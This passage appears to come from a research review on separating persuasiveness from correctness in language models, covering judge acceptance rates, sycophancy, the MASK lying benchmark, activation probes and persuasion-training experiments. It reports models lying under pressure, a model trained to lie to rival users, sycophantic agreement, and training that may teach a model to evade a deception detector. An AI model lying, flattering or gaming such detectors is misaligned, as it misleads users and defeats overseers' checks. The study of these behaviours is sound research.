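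The criterion can also shift toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models audited restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how an assistant had checked them. The auditors could always see the reviews that exposed each planted error, and they caught at least 99% of the errors. But as the accounts grew more elaborate, the most suspicious auditor went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%, while two others barely changed.

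Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provide comparable data on people. Their 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a language model's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both. Counting a participant as accepting the model's answer when they submitted the same one, the published percentages give:

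| The answer came with | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first $d'$ is negative because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer seemed more plausible to begin with. Explanations made people more willing to accept either answer. Their effect on $d'$ is too small to distinguish from noise, since each value has a standard error of roughly 0.11. Sources improved discrimination, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

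A falling $d'$ does not prove faking either. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are blatant, and the judge accepts 10% of those, while the other half are subtle, and the judge accepts 50%. Then $a_0$ is 30%. If training fixes all the blatant mistakes, $a_0$ rises to 50% even though none of the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. To rule this out, researchers can limit the comparison to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

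In a small sample, a judge may accept every correct output, which makes $z(a_1)$ infinite. Researchers usually add half an observation to each cell of the table to keep it finite, so values of $d'$ near the extremes depend partly on that correction. If the two curves have different widths, a judge who only becomes more lenient can also appear to change in sensitivity. It therefore helps to publish the four counts along with $d'$ and $c$.

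### Choosing the judge and the task

People are the natural judges if the worry is about misleading people. But they can't judge the same question twice without the first judgment influencing the second, and they can't judge as many outputs as a model can. Cai and colleagues gave each of their model judges about 21,500 items, including arguments built on 41 different persuasion techniques. On average, the techniques worked no better than a plain justification. A model is also the right judge to test when a model supplies the training reward, or in prover-verifier games, where one model learns to convince another.

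Results from one model judge may not apply to people, or even to other models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models favored padded answers, Claude favored the shorter versions, and GPT-4o showed little preference. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the open-source judges rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation, while two of the six proprietary judges rejected them more often.

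A short time limit, like the three minutes in the disputed experiment on RLHF and misled judges, resembles the hurried reading that most outputs get, but it can make a model look more deceptive than it would to a careful reader. Some people hurry even without a limit. When Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public vote on models' answers in *RSI Arena*, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, discarding those from people who voted before they could have read both answers, along with other unreliable votes. It is probably best to test the same outputs under a short and a long limit and see how much of $a_0$ remains under the long one. The outputs should likewise be tested with and without access to sources, to separate how convincing the text is on its own from what withstands checking.

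Written answers let every judge read the same words. In a conversation, the model can respond to objections, which is closer to how people use it, but each judge sees different output and someone has to check every transcript for errors. The features that persuade judges may also differ between the two formats. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that in French voting data, bold text was much more weakly associated with winning in conversations of several turns than in single answers. However, users chose whether to keep talking, so the length of the conversation may not have caused the difference.

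Acceptance rates also count people who would have agreed anyway. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 78% of participants went along with a wrong answer given without an argument, and adding an explanation raised this by only five percentage points. Measuring the judge's belief before and after seeing the output isolates the output's effect, but people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) therefore placed their key question among others about social media and climate change. They asked 616 British participants, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Compared with people who didn't have this conversation, participants moved 0.96 points towards the model's view when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38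 points when it held the opposite. Participants rated the model as similarly persuasive in both cases, which suggests that people's ratings of how convincing something was are a poor measure of whether it convinced them.

With a model as the judge, researchers can often read the belief directly, as the probability it gives to each answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, use this in their targeted persuasion score. Let $p$ be the judge's probabilities for the possible answers to a question, $p'$ its probabilities after it reads some text, and $\sigma$ the target distribution that the text argues for. The score is

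$$W(p,\sigma) - W(p',\sigma),$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between answers. If the target is a single answer $a^*$ and every move costs the same, $W(p,\sigma)$ is just the probability on other answers, $1-p(a^*)$, and the score reduces to $p'(a^*)-p(a^*)$. A text that raises the judge's probability for "Tagalog" as Austria's official language from 0.02 to 0.40 scores 0.38, even if the judge still answers "German".

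The score can also account for how far apart the answers are. On a scale from 0 to 9, a text that moves a judge's film rating from 3 to 7 when the target is 9 scores $(6-2)/9 = 0.44$, even though the judge never gives the target rating. Nguyen and colleagues put one bad review among nine good ones and found that it had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern wasn't visible in the judge's top answer. The score needs a finite list of answers, and they computed it only from next-token probabilities, which may not distinguish answers that begin with the same token. The score also doesn't depend on which answers are true, so to study separability, researchers would average it separately over texts that argue for right answers and for wrong ones.

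Persuasiveness and correctness are easiest to measure separately on questions with a known answer. Contested opinions matter more in public life, but they have no correct side to score against. For these, researchers can split each argument into factual claims and check each claim, as researchers did in a persuasion experiment with 76,977 people. This measures whether the argument is accurate, but not whether its conclusion is right, because a misleading argument can consist entirely of true statements.

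### Length, tone, formatting and number of claims

If a model's wrong answers happen to be longer than its right ones, a judge who prefers long answers will seem to prefer answers because they are wrong. The cleanest remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change one feature at a time, though edits can have side effects. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 answers with versions edited for wordiness or sentiment, to check that the edits hadn't made them worse. Adding only a note before or after the answer avoids this problem because the answer itself doesn't change.

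In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The responses included a long explanation, a short one or none, and opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations and surer wording both raised people's confidence, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random correct answer got a higher estimate than a random wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, while guessing would give 50%. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, but Cai and colleagues' findings on 2026 models look similar.

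Tone can carry information about whether an answer is correct. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers 75–78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched that confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Controlling for tone in such cases would remove part of what makes the output honest.

The effect of expressed confidence depends on what the experiment measures. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral scenario, often with a planted error. Confident phrasing cut the odds that participants reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral phrasing, but left their agreement and trust almost unchanged. This estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so confident phrasing may have made people less inclined to report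 errors at all, rather than worse at finding them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), showing high or low confidence next to a chatbot's answer had only a small effect on how accurate people thought it was. The effect on a model judge was far larger in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026). Replacing hedged wording with assertive wording in a note that argued for a wrong answer raised the judge's error rate by 16 percentage points, and by 27 when the note also gave a reason.

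The number of claims is harder to hold fixed, because an argument with more claims is usually longer and gives the judge more to check. Cai and colleagues found that arguments packed with information lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 14.4 points and threats lowered it by 15.2, though raters put the two at opposite ends of the scale for rhetoric. More assertions gave Chen and colleagues' auditors more grounds for doubt. Researchers should report the number of false claims as well as the share of true ones, or compare arguments with the same number of claims. An argument with 20 claims, 5 of them false, has the same share of true claims as one with 4 claims, 1 of them false, but it exposes the reader to five times as many falsehoods.

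### What style-controlled leaderboards adjust for

Public leaderboards show the effect of style in ordinary use. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a strength $\beta$ for each model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style, so that

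$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}.$$

Here $f$ is the length in tokens or the number of headers, lists or bold passages, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes across all models. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

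The adjustment can change rankings a lot. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one model that used heavy formatting fell by 48. Individual features had modest effects. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 52.6 to 47.4. In Huang and colleagues' vote, the longer answer won 72% of the time when there was a winner. The top two models scored 1,182 and 1,161 before the adjustment, and 1,095 and 1,094 after it.

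But $\beta$ measures whatever preference remains after the adjustment, which may not be a preference for correctness. If a longer answer wins because it is more complete, the adjustment removes some genuine quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of capability and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking tracked them better. The adjustment may also leave some of the advantage of length in place. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one model's adjusted score rose 172 points relative to a reference model between two rounds, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Most importantly, nobody has marked the answers on these sites as right or wrong, so we can't get $a_1$ and $a_0$ from the votes, with or without style control.

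### Agreeing with a user and persuading one

A sycophantic answer can also win approval without being correct. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. Sycophancy differs from persuasion in that the model moves its output towards the judge's belief instead of moving the judge's belief towards its output. If someone thinks that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, it may get a good rating without changing their mind.

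Tests of sycophancy accordingly vary what the user says and measure whether the model's answer changes, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports $d'$ and $c$ for such tests, but with the model as the judge. When users simply insisted on their view, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to 40% of those who were right and 3% of those who were wrong. When users kept pressing, these rates rose to 83% and 21%. Its $d'$ hardly changed, from 1.63 to 1.72, while $c$ fell from 1.08 to −0.07. These numbers measure how persuadable the model is, and a model that never gave way to a mistaken user could still write very convincing wrong answers.

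In the conversations that Frantzi and colleagues studied, sycophantic behavior predicted that participants would find the model more persuasive, but not that their opinions would change. This suggests that how persuasive people find a model can differ from how much it changes their opinions, but the evidence is weak. The model was sycophantic in around 90% of conversations, so there were few non-sycophantic ones for comparison, and the researchers didn't assign the behavior at random. The margin of error also includes an effect on opinion as large as the smaller of the two opinion shifts.

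An output that agrees with the judge can still raise $a_0$ when the judge already holds a false belief, and *SWAY* (2026) cites findings that such agreement makes people surer of false beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth. An experiment on persuasion therefore needs judges who are undecided or disagree with the output, as in the puzzle experiments of Jones and colleagues. Similarly, the steering vectors of Baez and colleagues change how often a model gives in to a user, but they might not change how persuasive its arguments are.

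## Testing whether a model's answers depart from what it knows

Acceptance rates measure how often a judge believes wrong answers, but not whether the model had the right answer when it gave a wrong one, so they can't distinguish the knowing case from the unknowing one. To tell them apart, researchers take outputs that are wrong by an independent standard and look for the right answer elsewhere in the same model, mainly in three places.

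| Where the right answer turns up | What this adds | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a neutral question | The model can give the right answer when nothing pushes it towards a wrong one | Luck, or a new prompt that makes the question easier |
| Probabilities of the answer tokens | The original prompt was enough for the model to tell right from wrong | Wrong options that look odd in themselves |
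| Probe on the activations | The network holds information that its answer probabilities lack | A probe that tracks something other than the truth |

A model can correct some of its wrong answers by chance when it is asked again. Suppose its answers vary between attempts and it gets a certain kind of question right 70% of the time. If researchers repeat the questions it got wrong, it will get about 70% of them right, even with the same prompt. Researchers therefore have to repeat the original prompt too, and count only the improvement that the neutral wording brings beyond that.

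### Asking again without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned the neutral question into a test with 1,500 items. Each item concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pushes the model towards a false statement about the fact, and others ask about it neutrally. A second language model identifies what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the neutral answer. The neutral answer is also checked against the truth, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake counts as inaccurate but honest.

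Ren and colleagues ask for the neutral answer three times to check that it is stable. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would still give the same answer all three times a quarter of the time, so for those questions they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie.

In their 2025 tests, Grok 2 lied on 63% of items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies matched their labels 84% of the time.

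The best scores have risen since then. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished items, lists top scores of about 96%, although many older models score near 50%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the improvement hasn't been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that this model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely than they were to obey instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most still fit the pattern in which more computation goes with less honesty, but two were far more honest than expected from that pattern and were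 also among the most accurate.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model states its beliefs. The score is the share of items on which the model didn't lie, so evasive replies and items where the model had no consistent belief also count toward it. On the leaderboard, these make up roughly 25–35% of responses. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying 73% of the time, but no model openly stated its belief more than 46% of the time. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, objects that a model could improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

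MASK is better at showing that a model had the right answer than at explaining why it gave a different one. Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not separately check whether the model had it. In 27% of the leaderboard's items, the model's private instructions contain the facts and encourage it to give the user a false account. A model that complies may be following instructions or playing a role, and the replication also makes this point. The result for Mythos 5.1 fits this explanation, because that model's willingness to assert falsehoods depended on what it was asked to do and how harmful it thought the claim was.

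A neutral question can also fail to reveal what a model knows, because the model might still try to satisfy the person asking. A model that always answered with what people would conclude for themselves, like the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues, could give the same false answer to both prompts. MASK would then record an honest mistake. Training against dishonesty might produce such a model by accident. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes lowering the reward when another language model detects harmful tendencies, such as deception, in an output. It also reports measurements of deception from a modified version of MASK. Training a model with this penalty may make it more honest, but may also teach it to avoid whatever the other model detects.

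### A model that answered YES every time

The probabilities of the answer tokens come from the original prompt, so using them avoids comparing two different conversations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much information these probabilities can contain. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half each had one change that made them invalid. For example, one valid conclusion was that an application builds successfully and the testing system marks a module as tested, and the invalid version swapped the application and the module. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

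Before it writes a token, a model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The difference between the logits for YES and NO is the margin, $m$, and it fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})} = e^{m}.$$

If the model has to choose one of the two words, it chooses YES whenever $m$ is above zero. The margin was above zero for every item, but it tended to be higher for the valid conclusions. A randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 89% of the time. This is an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

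The model could therefore rank the conclusions quite well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff from 0 to about 2.93, which means accepting YES only when it is at least 19 times as probable as NO. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures. Each time, the researchers chose the cutoff using 29 of them and tested it on the remaining one. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 81%.

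Signal detection theory predicts this figure. The model's sensitivity, $d'$, was 1.72. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff is halfway between their peaks and gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2) = \Phi(0.86) \approx 0.81$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The model discriminated reasonably well, but its own cutoff was extremely lenient, so it tended to accept conclusions whether or not they were valid.

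Two other repairs worked equally well. In one, Villuri and colleagues put the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, and accuracy was again 81%. In the other, they left the cutoff at zero and added four worked examples to the prompt. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the cutoff to almost exactly zero, and accuracy again reached 81%. The examples changed the ranking of the items much less than they changed the average margin.

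The probe did slightly better than the margin. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on activations from the middle of the network and tested it on logical structures it hadn't seen. It reached an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.96, which is 0.46 above guessing. The margin's AUC was already 0.39 above guessing, so more than four fifths of the apparently hidden knowledge was present in the model's output probabilities. Comparing the probe only with the model's answers would therefore overstate how much knowledge was hidden. In the version with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.01.

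### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information about the truth:

| | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better cutoff |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is no knowledge to recover |

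The small model was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealed knowledge. To check that their method could also detect an absence of knowledge, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. The wrong positions were the right ones for other ants, so a position alone didn't show whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, which suggests that the model hadn't worked out where the ant was. On paths of two or three steps, they were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model seems to have partly worked it out.

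If a test doesn't find the knowledge in a model, the model may still have had it earlier. Training may have removed it, and some training for persuasion weakens a model's recognition of fabrications. Researchers need to run the test before and after training to find out.

Some failures don't fit the table. When Villuri and colleagues told a larger model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model could tell the two kinds apart but swapped the labels, which no cutoff can fix. The version with 8 billion weights wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies. Its free-form accuracy was 85%, compared with 94% for the margin with a fitted cutoff.

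All of these gaps between answer and knowledge arose without a judge rewarding the answers. The small model was already biased towards YES by 2.6 standard deviations before developers fine-tuned it. Training on approval might create a similar bias by rewarding agreement, but the bias alone wouldn't show that such training had caused it. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the training. Across five models and 90 versions of the prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the cutoff (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC changed far less.

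The tasks were artificial and the models small, so larger models that answer open-ended questions may more often encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. These tests found slight evidence of this in the version with 4 billion weights. A probe gave the right verdict on 63% of that model's mistakes, compared with 50% for guessing, but the model made only 82 mistakes.

### When the reasoning is right but the answer is wrong

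Many models now write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer, so the right answer can also appear there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering any evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the right answer was C, but then answered D.

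Li and colleagues took questions that the model first got right and later got wrong, and examined the trace at the first wrong answer. In the trace, the model still reached the right conclusion 51% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 50% of the time on a harder set. When they switched off the model's reasoning mode, these figures fell to 13% and 15%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers.

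Reasoning appears mainly to prevent ordinary mistakes, in which the model loses the right conclusion as well as the right answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the model gave way on 179 without reasoning and 67 with it. It lost the right conclusion in about 156 of the 179 cases and 33 of the 67. The right conclusion was still present in the rest, about 23 cases without reasoning and 34 with it.

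Li and colleagues also examined the answer probabilities immediately after the trace. When the trace was right and the answer wrong, the right letter was still the most probable one 84% of the time, so the error in those cases must have arisen while the model was writing its reply. The failures were most common after the user had named a specific wrong option. They suggest that the model's attention to that letter influenced the reply, which could happen without the model having decided to please anyone.

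Some of the traces were also less clear than the labels imply. When GPT-4o served as a second judge of 100 such traces, it agreed with the labels on 86 but found no clear conclusion in 13. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answers to match its traces, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell. The traces discussed both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the model often chose the wrong one.

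A model also produces its trace, and a judge may see it. If training rewards convincing traces, an answer in the trace, whether right or wrong, becomes weaker evidence of what the network represents.

### How probes mislead

A probe can appear to detect knowledge when it only detects something visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write conclusions instead of checking them. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The model's failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot without access to its activations.

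Plausibility caused a milder version of the same problem in the YES–NO task. A probe still scored 0.82 after the researchers removed the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows. Negated conclusions in particular tended to sound wrong by themselves. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, the probe scored only 0.59 without the premises, compared with 0.92 with them, so these items are better evidence that the network was checking the logic.

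A probe can also learn the wrong thing from good labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully if the user is an ally and report the opposite if the user is a rival.

| User | True bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
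| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either one, and more data from allies wouldn't show which. For rivals, the two are always opposites, so if the probe's AUC for the true bit is $x$ on these trials, its AUC for the required answer is $1-x$.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. An AUC near zero means the probe ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as we'd expect if it were tracking the answer the model was about to give. If the model had erased the true bit, the AUC would be near 0.5. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit.

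The usual check on a probe, testing it on new examples of the same kind, doesn't reveal this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Looking at several layers can help, because in the models that showed the reversal, probes trained on allies often tracked the true bit correctly in earlier layers.

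A probe for faked approval that is trained only on questions the judge gets right might track either the truth or the answer the judge would accept. The training of Christiano and colleagues' reporter has the same ambiguity. Researchers therefore also need questions that the judge gets wrong but somebody else can answer correctly.

Jayabahu's remedy has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of user may owe some of its advantage to having about twice as many examples. It also needed labelled lies, which are hard to collect if nobody has caught the model lying. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a retained copy of the prompt instead of a conclusion the model had reached. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe could still recover it perfectly from the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, but none of the models in that version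 lied reliably.

### What would show that the judge matters

A gap between a model's answer and its knowledge shows that the model represents the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model gave a wrong one to win the judge's acceptance, which the knowing case requires. The gap may instead arise because the model has a badly placed cutoff, confuses its labels, follows an instruction to lie, or repeats a letter the user has just mentioned.

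The gap also doesn't show that separate circuits handle persuasiveness and correctness. In the small YES–NO model, a single misplaced number accounted for most of the gap. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, either. In Jayabahu's model that always lied to rivals, steering along the direction that best revealed the true bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

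Researchers can test whether the judge's acceptance matters by keeping the question and the evidence the same and changing only what the model is told about the judge. Jayabahu's game comes close to this test, since the prompts for an ally and a rival differ by one word, and changing that word reversed the model's answer. But the game rewarded the model for lying to rivals whether or not a rival would have believed the lie. It therefore shows that a model can adapt its answer to its listener while the truth remains readable inside the model, but not that the model does so to gain acceptance.

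A better test would vary both what the judge believes and whether the judge's opinion determines the score. The table shows the answer to expect under each of three possible explanations when the model knows the truth.

| What the model is told | Fixed bias towards one answer | Deference to the judge's opinion | Seeking the judge's acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge knows the right answer and sets the score | Wrong | Right | Right |
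| The judge believes a wrong answer and sets the score | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The judge believes a wrong answer, but an answer key sets the score | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Only the last row distinguishes deference from seeking acceptance. A model that defers to people out of habit would still do so when their opinion doesn't count toward the score, whereas a model that optimizes for a high score would switch to the truth. Experiments on reward-seeking use a similar contrast between what different parties want.

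Changing the prompt could itself cause errors. The new wording might shift the model's cutoff for answering YES, which would push all its answers in one direction. The judge should therefore wrongly favor YES on some questions and NO on others, because a model that picks answers the judge will accept would follow the judge in both directions. The model might also treat the judge's belief as evidence and update its own estimate of the right answer, so researchers have to confirm, with a neutral question or a suitable probe, that this estimate is still correct under each description of the judge.

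A positive result would be strong evidence for the knowing case, but a negative one would be harder to interpret. The model may not treat the prompt's description of the judge as accurate. It may also have learned during training to give the answers people tend to accept, regardless of who is reading. To detect that, researchers would have to train copies of a model with judges who make different mistakes, and see whether each copy learns to give the wrong answers its judge accepts while still representing the right ones.

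## Testing what training for persuasion or approval does to correctness

Researchers test for training-signal separability by rewarding a model for changing a judge's mind or winning the judge's approval, but not for being correct. They measure persuasiveness and correctness before and after training, and ideally at several checkpoints in between.

Checkpoints are useful because persuasiveness and correctness may change at different times. A model could become more accurate early on, while it still has easy mistakes to fix, and learn to bluff only later. If accuracy rose and then fell back during training, a comparison of only the first and last versions might show no change.

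A good test also includes a second training run from the same starting point that rewards truth. If accuracy stays flat in that run too, the model was probably unable to learn the task, and flat accuracy under a persuasion reward is little evidence of what that reward does.

### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

The largest experiment of this kind optimized a model's replies for persuasion without retraining the model that wrote them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, and all participants rated it again. The models were told to argue for a particular side. Their persuasive effect is the difference in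 average final rating between the participants who talked with a model and a control group.

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, called reranking, leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged, so it can only select from replies the model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning can make a model write replies it would otherwise almost never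 write, so it might have larger effects on both persuasion and accuracy.

The table compares reranking with three other changes. The first two rows are for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. The last row is for models of different sizes that all had the same training after their initial training on text prediction.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
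|---|---|---|
| Reranking with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (within chance) | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.83 | Higher |

The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusions and also gives baselines. Without reranking, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so reranking made them about a third more persuasive. Commercial models moved opinions by 9.8 points without reranking, and reranking added only about 0.6. Their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

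Reranking increased persuasion but slightly reduced accuracy, and fine-tuning increased accuracy but did not reliably increase persuasion. This is evidence of training-signal separability in both directions. But larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the two can also improve together.

Llama models trained to copy 9,270 very persuasive conversations did not become more persuasive. Some of those conversations came from GPT-4o, so the models may have picked up its handling of facts more easily than whatever made it convincing. But fine-tuning can also make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on persuasive arguments, and its texts then changed readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than before. Further training on pairs of more and less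 persuasive arguments added only 0.03. Their model had already been fine-tuned on conspiracy texts to stop it refusing, and people read its texts instead of talking to it. Whether fine-tuning or a preference signal increases persuasiveness more therefore seems to depend on the setup.

### More claims, and more false ones

The number of claims the models made partly explains the drop in accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Across all conditions in the experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variability in persuasion.

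The number of claims explains much less of the effect of reranking. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Reranking added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect. Unless the added claims were unusually persuasive, the reward model must have selected replies mostly for other qualities.

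Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether inaccuracy itself makes a model more persuasive. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. But they also compared all conditions and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims.

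So the false claims look like a by-product of producing more claims, perhaps because a model that must keep supplying facts runs out of accurate ones. This would be the unknowing case, since the model gains nothing from a claim being false and doesn't need to represent it as false. People would still hear many more false claims. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims per conversation. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims per conversation.

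The pressure to add claims may be weaker when the goal is an action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructions to use information were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mix of strategies. The effect on accuracy could therefore depend on what the reward measures. Approving an answer is also an action, although it takes much less than giving a campaign a name and email address.

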